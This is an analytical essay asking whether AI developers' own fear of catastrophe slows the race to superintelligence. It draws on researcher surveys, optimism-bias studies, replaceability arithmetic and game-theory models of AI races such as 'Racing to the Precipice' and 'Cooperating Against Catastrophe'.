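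The survey asked how likely future AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median had been 5% and the mean 16.2% a year earlier. AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the question and found that 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or higher, and 26% put it at 25% or higher.

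The leaders who put the risk at 10% to 25% are therefore at or above the median for their field. The survey gives no reason to think they are unusually complacent. But Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything. If the true risk were 20%, the least worried quarter would be underestimating it by a factor of at least 20, and someone in that quarter could be running an AI company.

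People who work at frontier developers are probably under-represented in the AI Impacts survey, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to find respondents. Respondents also disagreed about how fast AI should develop globally over the next five years, with 34% preferring a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

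Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% of whom named existential risk as their main concern. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts result, because people can think a disaster 10% likely and still worry more about other things. But it weakens the survival argument, since a danger developers rarely think about won't affect many of their decisions.

### Are the warnings marketing?

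A leader who only pretends to be afraid has no survival incentive, so it matters whether the warnings are sincere. Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's post, which came weeks before Anthropic's planned share sale, for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing. The theory behind fear marketing is that people will think an AI that could destroy the world is worth paying for.

In Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says he thinks companies that say they want to slow down are really asking the government to protect them from competitors. He points out that they can slow down without anyone's permission. Amodei answers that competition law could treat a joint slowdown as collusion, so the companies would need at least a legal waiver.

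The blogger Scott Alexander replied to these theories in October 2026. He argues that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside. He cites the AI Impacts survey, in which most respondents were academics, and the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton is a weaker example than Alexander suggests, because he worked at Google until 2023. But marketing does not easily explain warnings from people who were willing to give up money to speak. Kokotajlo, for instance, refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

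Alexander's second argument is that company leaders were giving these warnings before they had anything to sell. Amodei took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he was already worried that competing companies would neglect safety. This is good evidence that his concern is real, though he could still choose his words today with investors in mind.

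Companies also seem to discourage the talk of danger that is supposedly their marketing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, says that current employees are under pressure not to discuss extinction, especially at Anthropic. Altman has sometimes played down the danger too. *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that when he testified to Congress in 2023, he listed concerns such as privacy and disinformation but left out the threat to human existence he had described in 2015.

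Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, rejected the marketing theory, saying he would give up all his shares "for a 1% higher chance we make it out of this situation alive". He expected many colleagues to feel the same. Zeteo questions whether they will still say so when the shares are worth billions. Nobody has offered them this trade, so his statement shows that he is afraid but not how much he would sacrifice.

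Marketing might explain why a company repeats a warning at a convenient moment, but it is a poor explanation for its leaders' worry. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* makes a more interesting criticism, that the industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and now seems to believe it. If so, developers may sincerely exaggerate the danger, which would make them more careful. But people who believe in their own genius may also overestimate their ability to control it.

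### Safer in one's own hands

Several leaders put the risk at 10% or more and keep building, so ignorance of the danger can't explain their conduct. Some may be willing to accept a high risk. Others may think the danger is smaller when their own company does the work.

Suppose the head of one of five companies believes the chance of catastrophe is 25% if a rival builds superintelligence first, but only 10% if their own company does. If all five are equally likely to win, the overall risk is 22%. The executive can sincerely warn the public about this risk and still believe that quitting would increase it. The other four executives may reason the same way, but at most one of the five can be right that their company is the safest.

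Nanda told Palisade that he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. According to *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit, Kokotajlo says that senior people at the companies see themselves as the "good side" and think that stopping would make things worse. He is a critic who left OpenAI in 2024, so this is his impression of other people's beliefs. Hubinger gave his own view in a post, writing that he believes Anthropic is trying its best and that it doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

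Psychologists have studied a similar tendency, optimism bias, since Neil Weinstein published *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980). He asked 258 students to compare their own chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. On average, they thought good events were more likely to happen to them and bad events, such as divorce or a drinking problem, were less likely. For bad events, the bias was stronger when the students thought people could control the outcome. AI developers have an unusual amount of control over their own systems, so they may be especially prone to this bias.

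Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn (2011), in a critique subtitled *A Cautionary Note*, argued that such results could appear even if nobody was biased. Suppose 90 people in a group of 100 have a 1% risk of a disease and the other ten have a 41% risk. The average risk is 5%, so 90 people can truthfully say their risk is below average. On a scale from −3 to +3, the 90 might choose −2, while the other ten can't go higher than +3. The group's average answer is then −1.5, which looks like optimism although everyone is right.

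In the same way, four of five AI companies could truthfully call themselves safer than average if the fifth were extremely dangerous. The objection fails if each of the five thinks it is the safest, because only one can be right. Still, nobody knows the companies' true risks, so Weinstein's results only make it plausible that developers are too optimistic.

People don't necessarily see a danger clearly just because their own money is at stake. Some mortgage managers bought homes for themselves before the crash of 2008 because they didn't recognize the risk.

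### Forgetting that rivals are good too

The economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo (1999) tested one way in which competitors become overconfident. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, groups of 12 to 16 students repeatedly decided whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight successful firms. The successful entrants shared $50, with more for those ranked higher. Each of the other entrants lost $10, and students who stayed out gained and lost nothing. If nine students entered a market with room for four, the five who failed lost $50 in total, so the group made no profit.

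The ranking was determined by chance in some rounds and by a test of skill, such as a trivia quiz, in others. More students entered when skill mattered. For half of the sessions, the economists had told volunteers in advance that people good at trivia could earn more. In these sessions, the increase in entry was much larger, and the entrants in the skill rounds usually lost money as a group.

The volunteers were paid to predict how many people would enter, and their predictions implied that the average entrant would lose money. They entered anyway, each expecting to do better than average. They apparently did not consider that the other volunteers had also signed up because they were good at trivia.

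The founders of AI companies are similarly self-selected. Someone who starts a company because they are unusually good at AI safety may compare themselves with an average engineer, when the relevant comparison is with other founders who had the same idea. They may then overestimate how much their joining makes the world safer.

But losing $10 is very different from causing a catastrophe, and overconfidence isn't universal. In *Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Don Moore and Daylian Cain (2007) found that too many people entered easy contests and too few entered difficult ones. Aligning superintelligence looks difficult, which should discourage people from starting AI companies. Those who start them anyway may be people who think alignment is easier than it looks.

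### It takes only one mistake

Even unbiased developers could cause a disaster, because each can make an honest mistake. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group whose members all want the same thing and can each act alone. Even if most members realise that an action is harmful, the one who most overestimates its benefits may still go ahead. This becomes more likely as the group grows.

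Suppose five companies have each built an unsafe system, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging its system safe and releasing it. The chance that all five avoid the mistake is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one makes it is about 67%. With ten companies, it would be 89%.

The developers at all five companies may be equally afraid of dying. Their fear helps only if it makes them better at recognising danger, for example by making them test more thoroughly. If fear halved each company's chance of a mistake from 20% to 10%, the chance of at least one unsafe release would still be 41%.

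These numbers hold only if the companies make mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same flawed test, they might all make the same mistake. The chance of any unsafe release would then be only 20%, but if it happened, all five would release unsafe systems.

Sharing evidence weakens the curse. Suppose five companies are considering the same design, which has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and each company's own tests give the right answer 80% of the time. A company whose tests indicate that the design is safe should put the chance of danger at 20%. If it then learns that the other four ran separate tests and all found danger, it should raise its estimate to more than 98%.

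A company could still ignore the others, so Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each member should sometimes defer to the group, for example by following a majority vote. If at least three of the five companies had to agree before any of them released a design, the chance of approving a dangerous one would fall from 67% to about 6%. They would still approve a safe one 94% of the time.

Outside evaluation can also help. In the earlier example of five companies with separate unsafe systems, each company might also need approval from its own evaluator, who misses the danger 20% of the time. If the evaluators' mistakes are independent of the companies', each company's chance of an unsafe release falls to 4%, and the chance of at least one such release falls to about 18%. An evaluator who relied on the company's own tests would be much less useful, because both would tend to miss the same dangers.

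The evaluators in this example can also block a release. Hindustan Times reports that Altman has committed to having independent safety auditors monitor OpenAI's conduct. If the auditors can only give advice, an executive who is sure the system is safe can still release it.

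## Does one developer's caution matter if others will build it anyway?

An executive who sees the danger clearly and wants to live can still keep building if they think stopping wouldn't make them safer. Replaceability is the belief that if one developer holds back, another will build the same system anyway. If replacement were certain, immediate and at least as dangerous, a developer's own caution would no longer lower the risk, and the fourth premise of the survival argument would fail.

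### What developers have said

The belief that others will build AI anyway helped to create OpenAI. On 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the people who built it would receive start-up pay. Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation." Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from the records of Musk's later lawsuit against Altman.

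Musk said in 2025 that AI was happening with or without him and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. This is a weaker claim than Altman's view that a new developer could improve the outcome, because Musk said only that staying out wouldn't stop AI from being developed.

After a 2023 open letter called for a pause, Hinton objected that "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here", according to Fortune (2023). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the situation "sort of a collective action problem", meaning that each developer has a reason to continue even if they would all be better off stopping.

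*Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values Anthropic wants its AI models to have, calls the company's strategy a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave the frontier to less careful ones. The document adds that commercial success lets the company study the most capable models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms.

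These statements run together three claims:

- Stopping would change nothing, because someone else would build an equally dangerous system just as soon.
- Stopping would make things worse, because whoever took over would be less careful.
- Taking part gives a developer influence over how everyone else builds.

If stopping would change nothing, then building does neither harm nor good. Developers can easily slip from saying their work makes no difference to saying it protects the public, but the second claim is justified only if they are safer than whoever would replace them or can make others safer.

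### The arithmetic of stopping

Suppose a developer who builds superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they stop, someone else builds it with probability r, and that system causes a catastrophe with probability q. Stopping therefore leaves a risk of r × q, which the table shows for several values of r and q.

| Danger of a rival's system (q) | 50% chance that a rival builds it (r) | 70% chance | 90% chance | Certain |
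|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4% | 5.6% | 7.2% | 8% |
| 10% | 5% | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| 12% | 6% | 8.4% | 10.8% | 12% |
| 20% | 10% | 14% | 18% | 20% |

If a rival is 90% likely to replace a developer that stops (r) and has a 12% risk of causing a catastrophe (q), stopping looks slightly worse than building, because it raises the risk from 10% to 10.8%. If replacement is only 70% likely, stopping looks better, because it lowers the risk to 8.4%. If the rival is no more dangerous than the developer, stopping lowers the risk by one percentage point even when replacement is 90% likely.

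In the 90% column, the case for building rests on the developer's system being about two percentage points less risky than a rival's. Nobody can measure these risks that precisely, and AI researchers' estimates differ by far more than two points. If the developer's system is in fact as dangerous as the rival's, at 12%, stopping would have cut the risk from 12% to 10.8%, so a little optimism about one's own company is enough to reverse the answer.

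OpenAI's early history suggests that it can take more than a little optimism to believe a new developer will be safer than its rival. Altman had wanted an alternative to Google, but by September 2017 Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman were worried about the one they were building. In an email, they told Musk that the proposed company structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence. They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create an AI dictatorship, and they thought it a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could do the same. In the same email they told Altman that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement. Some of the people best placed to know were therefore unsure whether OpenAI would be safer than Google.

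Even a company that is more careful than others may not be much safer. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) considers the possibilities that existing safety methods are nearly good enough, that safety will take a great deal of work, and that nobody can make very powerful AI safe. Extra care matters mostly if safety is difficult but achievable. Suppose there is a 20% chance that safety is impossible and a 5% chance that it is difficult but achievable, and that in the difficult case a careful company fails 10% of the time and a careless one 50%. The overall risk is then 20.5% if the careful company builds and 22.5% if the careless one does. If the careful company stops and there is a 90% chance that a careless one replaces it, the risk is about 20.3%, so stopping is slightly safer. If the chances were instead 10% that safety is impossible and 20% that it is difficult but achievable,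 the risk would be 12% if the careful company built and 18% if it stopped, so it should build.

### What replaceability does to a selfish developer

So far the calculation has been about everyone's safety. A selfish developer also counts the prize they give up by stopping. If stopping eliminated a 10% risk of death, they would go ahead only if success would make their life more than about 11% better. If a rival is 90% likely to build an equally dangerous system, stopping raises their chance of survival only from 90% to 91%. They would then go ahead for an improvement of just over 1%.

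In this example, replaceability therefore weakens the survival incentive about tenfold, even though no one misjudges the danger or cares less about dying. A one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of death is worth about $18 million to the founder who spends 100 times the average if risk aversion (γ) is 1, and about $1.2 billion if it is 2. Both amounts are much less than an Anthropic co-founder's $14 billion stake.

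The example assumes that the developer gains nothing when a rival succeeds. Someone who mainly wants AI to cure ageing could benefit from a rival's system too, so they would give up much less by stopping. People who want to build the AI themselves, or to own the company that does, are more tempted to go ahead.

### How complete is the replacement?

When one developer holds back, rivals rarely take its place at once. Suppose a system built today would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. If one company declines to build the system and another is certain to build an equally dangerous one six months later, the risk falls from 10% to about 9.5%. The reduction is small, but it grows with the length of the delay.

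How much delay a developer causes by stopping depends on how far ahead it is. A company a year behind the leader would probably cause none, but the leader could cause a good deal. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Anthropic as currently winning the race. If that is right, the company is harder to replace than it was in 2023, when it argued that safety researchers shouldn't fall far behind.

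The chance of replacement also depends on what the other companies decide. Suppose a developer has four rivals, each with a 44% chance of building the system if the developer stops. The chance that at least one does so is about 90%. If one rival also stops, the chance falls to 82%, and further departures reduce it to 69%, then 44%, then zero. Each rival that stops lowers the chance by more than the previous one did. If executives at all four rivals continue because of the 90% figure, their decisions help keep it that high.

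A new company doesn't necessarily replace an old one. Google kept developing AI after Altman and Musk founded OpenAI, and Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence have since joined them. The formula, however, assumes that only one system matters. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a rival will build a system with a 12% risk of catastrophe, whatever the developer does, and that the developer's own system would add an independent 10% risk. Taking part then raises the total risk from 10.8% to 19.7%. The developer's system could avoid raising the total only if it made later systems less dangerous, for example by helping people defend against them.

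New entrants can also speed up the whole field. According to Anthropic, several members of its founding team helped show in 2019 that AI models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. The same team led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model. The 2019 finding gave every company a reason to spend more on computing power. Other researchers would probably have found it too, but perhaps later.

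Anthropic says it must avoid letting safety-motivated research accelerate the deployment of dangerous technology, and that it generally doesn't publish work on making models more capable. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, but prioritised safety research over a public release until the gap with other companies' public models had narrowed. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic's restraint therefore didn't prevent the chatbot boom, though nobody can say whether releasing Claude earlier would have started it sooner.

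### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

Philosophers discussed the excuse that someone else will do it anyway long before anyone applied it to AI companies. In his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Jonathan Glover described a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did such work, but says that someone equally qualified would take the job if he refused. Glover took the excuse seriously because he thought the consequences of an act matter, but he also wanted to count side effects, such as how a refusal might influence other people.

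In the same paper, Glover imagines a hundred bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. Later, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, yet they all go hungry as before. Glover argues that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm, even though no bandit made a noticeable difference to anyone.

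Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm. He imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases a thousand victims' pain by an amount too small to feel, but who together cause agony. In another case, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that were a good excuse, neither would have done anything wrong, which is absurd. Two companies that would each have built the same lethal system are in much the same position as the two gunmen.

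Parfit's conclusion is about right and wrong, though, while the survival argument depends on self-interest. A developer can accept a share of the blame and still have no selfish reason to stop.

Parfit also warned against ignoring very small chances when the stakes are large or people take the risk often. If there were 100 nuclear reactors with 1,000 components each, and each component had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe each day, we should expect a catastrophe about every ten days.

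This point is important for individual employees, who are much easier to replace than a company. *Making Sense of the Death Race* describes how an OpenAI researcher might reason that if they resign, OpenAI probably destroys the world anyway, and if OpenAI shuts down, Google does. By staying, they earn a six- or seven-figure salary and perhaps share in the winner's fame and power. The supplement describes this explanation as overemphasized but partly true. A psychologist writing in Down To Earth about Coxon's resignation from Anthropic likewise expects the companies simply to replace staff who leave over safety.

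Suppose one engineer's resignation would reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives on average, which is an excellent reason for a moral person to resign. But if the engineer values their own life at $10 million, the reduction in their own risk is worth $10 to them, so fear of death will hardly ever persuade a selfish employee to give up a well-paid job.

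### Many people taking small risks

In one of Grace's examples for AI Impacts, the same thing happens to a customer who can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or an AI lawyer for $100. The customer believes that the AI has bad motives and that people are gradually losing control of the world by giving such systems business. They care about this, but their own purchase adds very little to the problem, and they aren't willing to pay an extra $9,900 to avoid adding to it.

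Grace then considers replaceability. If many people separately choose whether to use dangerous AI systems, and all expect others to use them enough to destroy humanity anyway, each has a reason to use them too, even those who would have refused if the decision had been theirs alone. In her example of the person whose model has a 1% chance of being the dangerous one, a 90% chance that someone else would deploy an equally dangerous model reduces the benefit of calling off the project to 0.1 percentage points.

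She leaves open the possibility that people can slow AI down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay she published later in 2022, she pointed out that societies have restrained many valuable technologies, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and some research on recombinant DNA, without policing the whole world. She also questioned whether AI is an ordinary arms race. A country in an arms race has a strong reason to compete, because losing may leave it at the winner's mercy. But if the winner's system would kill everyone, winning is no better than losing, and the people on the other side don't want to die either. So whether racing makes sense depends on how much safer the world would be if one side won.

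AI may be harder to restrain than the technologies on her list. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market is now tied to expectations about AI. American companies and officials also fear that a unilateral US slowdown would give China the lead. These obstacles don't make it certain that others would replace a developer that held back. Karpf argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because technologies develop where the money is and regulation changes where that is.

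### What a company gives up by stopping

A company that stops also loses any influence it had over the companies that continue. Anthropic says its researchers need advanced models to study because some of the worst problems might appear only in systems with nearly human abilities, and some safety methods work only on large models. The company says that if safety turned out to be nearly impossible, its role would be to provide the evidence and warn others. Other developers might find that warning more convincing from a competitor that had built similar systems.

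In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that, with many companies able to build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously, including what safeguards they add and whether they hold back a system when something looks wrong. This is true, but one company's safeguards apply only to its own models. Even if Anthropic's models refuse to help someone make a biological weapon, a rival's model might still help.

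So influence over others could easily matter more than a company's own caution. In the earlier example of five equally matched companies, one carries a 10% risk and the others 25%. The careful company reduces the overall risk from 25% to 22%. If its example also leads the other four to cut their risk to 20%, the overall risk falls to 18%. But if competition from the careful company makes the other four hurry and raises their risk to 30%, the overall risk is 26%, higher than it would be without the careful company. Anthropic hopes for what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. It has had both imitators and competitors, but that doesn't show which effect is larger.

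A company can also use its position to make replacement less likely. In a June 2026 statement quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic said a meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions. OpenAI argued that same week that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

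A coordinated slowdown is the sensible response for someone who sincerely believes that they are replaceable. *Making Sense of the Death Race* complains that AI researchers who say China will build superintelligence first don't act as if they believed it. It argues that someone who thought it would be horrible for either side to build it would at least raise the idea of a treaty. That complaint was fairer when the paper appeared than it is now. Amodei used to argue that substantially slowing AI was unworkable because authoritarian countries would keep going. He still worries about them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but he now calls for companies to slow down how quickly they make AI more capable. Altman and Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf. If they meant it, each of the three has less reason than before to assume that the others will build it anyway.

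## Does a catastrophe that hits every competitor slow the race?

A developer who keeps building because a rival would build anyway is treating the rival's behaviour as fixed, though the people who run the rival also want to live and might slow down too. Economists and other researchers have built simple mathematical models of races in which a disaster caused by one competitor harms them all. This shared hazard makes competitors more careful in some models but not in others, and much of the difference comes from assumptions about what a rival does while a developer waits.

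### Two kinds of race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between developing AI at a normal pace and accelerating by putting less effort into safety. One of them is certain to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. That country gains A, and the other gains a smaller amount, B. If either country accelerates, both also lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

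In this example, A is 100, B is 20, and a country that accelerates alone has a 75% chance of being first. The table shows what a country can expect from each choice.

| | Rival keeps to the normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps to the normal pace | 60 | 40 − c |
| Country accelerates | 80 − c | 60 − c |

If c is 10, a country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. It gets 70 instead of 60 if the rival keeps to the normal pace, and 50 instead of 30 if the rival accelerates. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries accelerate and get 50 each, although they would get 60 each if both kept to the normal pace.

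If c is 40, a country that accelerates alone gets only 40, so it does better to keep to the normal pace as long as its rival does. The race is now a coordination game, in which neither side gains by abandoning mutual restraint. The change happens when

c > (½ − x)(A − B),

where x is the chance that a country at the normal pace beats one that accelerates. Put simply, the cost of a catastrophe has to exceed the advantage of being first. More exactly, it has to exceed only the part of that advantage that a country can expect to gain by accelerating alone. In the example, that is 20, although being first is worth 80 more than being second.

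A high c makes mutual restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If its rival accelerates, a country suffers the harm c whatever it does, so accelerating is still better by 20, whether c is 10, 40 or 4,000. Two countries that expect each other to race will therefore both race, however much they fear a catastrophe.

In reality, countries can change course during a race, so Abraham and colleagues also consider one with many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. Each country keeps to the normal pace until the other accelerates, and then accelerates permanently. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and both speeds are equally profitable in the meantime, a country that cheats has a head start for only one round. The cost needed to deter cheating then falls from 20 to 2. But the threat to accelerate in response doesn't work if countries can't tell when a rival has accelerated.

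*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that adding shared, cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to its model could create the conditions for cooperation.

### How dangerous does AI have to look?

A philosophy teacher's forum post from 2026, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates how high the risk must be before restraint becomes stable. If both sides pause, nothing changes. If one side builds superintelligence alone, it either wins or kills everyone. Building alone stops being worthwhile when the probability of doom exceeds

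W/(W + D),

where W is how good winning would be and D is how bad doom would be. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a coordination game at a 10% risk. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1% risk is enough.

For self-interested developers, the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game when the risk reaches the acceptable-risk threshold, g/(1 + g), where g is each developer's gain. That threshold is 33% for two founders who would each gain 50%, and just under 2% for two people who would each gain only 2%.

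When a commenter raised the hope of a longer life, the post's author replied that most people in government don't take it into account, but the heads of AI companies very well might. If they do, the risk could be high enough to give their governments a reason to agree on a pause while the companies are still in a prisoner's dilemma.

The post assumes that only the first superintelligence matters, because it can defeat or prevent any later one. If the losing side's system could also kill everyone, joining the race would add to the danger. The post notes that each side might then prefer to pause even if the other kept building.

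### When losing is almost as bad as dying

Much of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, several teams compete to build the first AI, and each decides how many safety precautions to take. Taking fewer precautions improves a team's chance of finishing first but makes its AI more likely to cause a disaster. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own success at 1, and a rival's success somewhere in between, depending on how hostile the teams are to each other.

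Suppose two teams are in a race where cutting corners matters as much as skill, and neither knows how capable it is. If they think a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, they take only half of the possible precautions, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If they think a rival's success would be half as good as their own, they take every precaution, and the risk is zero. With five teams, the risk is 80% in the first case and 60% in the second.

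A disaster that would be equally bad for every team restrains each of them only to the extent that it is worse than losing the race. A founder who would be fairly happy to see a competitor succeed therefore has a strong selfish reason to be careful. Beliefs like Musk's fear that Hassabis might create an AI dictatorship make these races dangerous because they weaken that reason by making losing seem worse.

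The risk also tends to rise when teams learn how capable they are. For the two hostile teams, it rises from 50% to 67%, because teams that discover they are weak, or that a rival is close behind, take fewer safety precautions.

### When the danger cancels out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan argues that making the catastrophe worse doesn't slow the race at all. Two competitors are ready to deploy AGI. V is what the technology is worth, I is the cost of deploying it, π is the probability that it is safe, and D is the harm that a catastrophe would do to each competitor. If the system is safe, the follower gets a share S of its value and the leader gets the rest. Their expected payoffs are

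Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term (1 − π)D appears in both lines, so it disappears when a competitor compares leading with following. Leading is better as soon as V exceeds

I/((1 − 2S)π).

This trigger for deploying doesn't depend on D, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. D does affect whether deployment is worthwhile in itself. The leader breaks even only when V reaches

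(I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π).

The next table assumes that the winner takes everything (S = 0), deployment costs 1, and the system is 80% likely to be safe.

| Harm from a catastrophe (D) | Trigger for deploying | Break-even value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 251.25 | 250 |

Tan calls the gap the "suicide region". When V is 10 and D is 100, for example, the leader expects to lose 13 and the follower expects to lose 20. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather lead than follow. The worse the catastrophe, the wider the gap becomes. (The paper's Proposition 3 has the sign reversed. It subtracts the break-even value from the trigger, and that difference falls as D rises.)

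If this were all that mattered, the survival argument would fail, because D would cancel even if it included the developers' own deaths. Tan also expects that smaller disasters wouldn't deter developers, because they wouldn't make the prize less valuable. Shah, by contrast, relied on small failures to make developers more careful.

If a developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, fear of catastrophe lowers the trigger and makes that developer hurry. For example, a company might believe that its system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 79%. Going first would then reduce its expected harm by 1% of D. Tan calls this extra reason to lead the "saviour premium". If D is 100, the premium is 1, which equals the cost of deployment, and the trigger falls from 1.25 to zero. If D is 1,000, the premium is ten times the cost of deployment.

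The same formula implies that fear would slow a company that thought its own system was more dangerous than its rival's. If it put the rival's chance of being safe at 81%, its trigger would rise to 2.5 when D is 100. But few companies are likely to believe that their own system is the more dangerous one.

Anything that only the leader has to pay also raises the trigger, and Tan proposes making developers liable for deploying unsafe systems. If the deployer alone had to pay a penalty of 100 after a catastrophe, the trigger in the table would rise from 1.25 to 26.25. Nobody could collect the penalty after an extinction, but Tan thinks it would still deter developers because they can't know beforehand whether a failure would be that severe.

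He also proposes sharing the prize. By his formulas, closing the gap when D is 100 would mean giving the loser about 49% of it, so it would hardly matter who won.

### When rivals can slow down together

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms develop AI, and each can change its speed at any time, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate, slower than a firm at full speed. There is no danger until the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge. After that, a disaster could happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow as its own AI improves and shrink as its rival's improves.

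The economists compare two ways the firms might behave. When racing, both firms always develop at full speed. When pacing, the leader holds back while the other catches up, and then both advance only as fast as safety does. Racing or pacing is stable if neither firm would gain by changing its own behaviour.

Developing at full speed increases a firm's profits at a rate α, and the rival's development at full speed reduces them at a rate β. Safety advances at a fraction g of full speed. In the table's example, α is 20% a year, β is 10% and g is one half.

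| Risk of disaster while racing | In the example | What is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 5% to 10% a year | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 10% a year | Only pacing |

The danger may grow as a race goes on, so Fudenberg and Koh use the constant yearly risk that would make racing just as valuable to the firms as it is under the changing risk.

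The lower cutoff comes from the extra growth the firms get when both race. Two evenly matched firms increase their profits by 10% a year if they race and by 5% if they pace. When the risk of disaster is below 5% a year, the faster growth is worth the risk to them, so they would race even if they trusted each other completely.

Between 5% and 10%, both firms would prefer that they both slow down, but neither benefits from slowing down alone. As in the coordination game, the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

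Above 10%, the firm in front gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. It gives up 10 percentage points of its own growth but faces no risk of disaster until the rival catches up. Racing is therefore no longer stable.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety advanced at 90% of full speed in this example, the cutoffs would be only 1% and 2%, because firms would give up little by waiting for it. But if AI is already far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. If AI companies are already in this position, the shared danger should restrain them less.

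Firms that cooperate won't necessarily choose the safe path either. Fudenberg and Koh describe cases in which both firms could earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

Pacing is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress. A firm that secretly accelerates can build a lead before its rival reacts, and it keeps that lead in the race that follows. In the example, if the firms discount future profits by 15% a year and the risk is constant at 5.5%, pacing fails when they can hide new systems for more than about a year. At a 7% risk, pacing holds even if they can hide them for nearly five years, and above the upper cutoff it holds however long they can hide them.

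The economists suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased systems could shorten the delay. In their model, a firm that sees its rival accelerate can respond, which gives the rival a reason not to accelerate. Information has nearly the opposite effect in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams choose their precautions once, so learning about a rival can only make them more or less willing to gamble.

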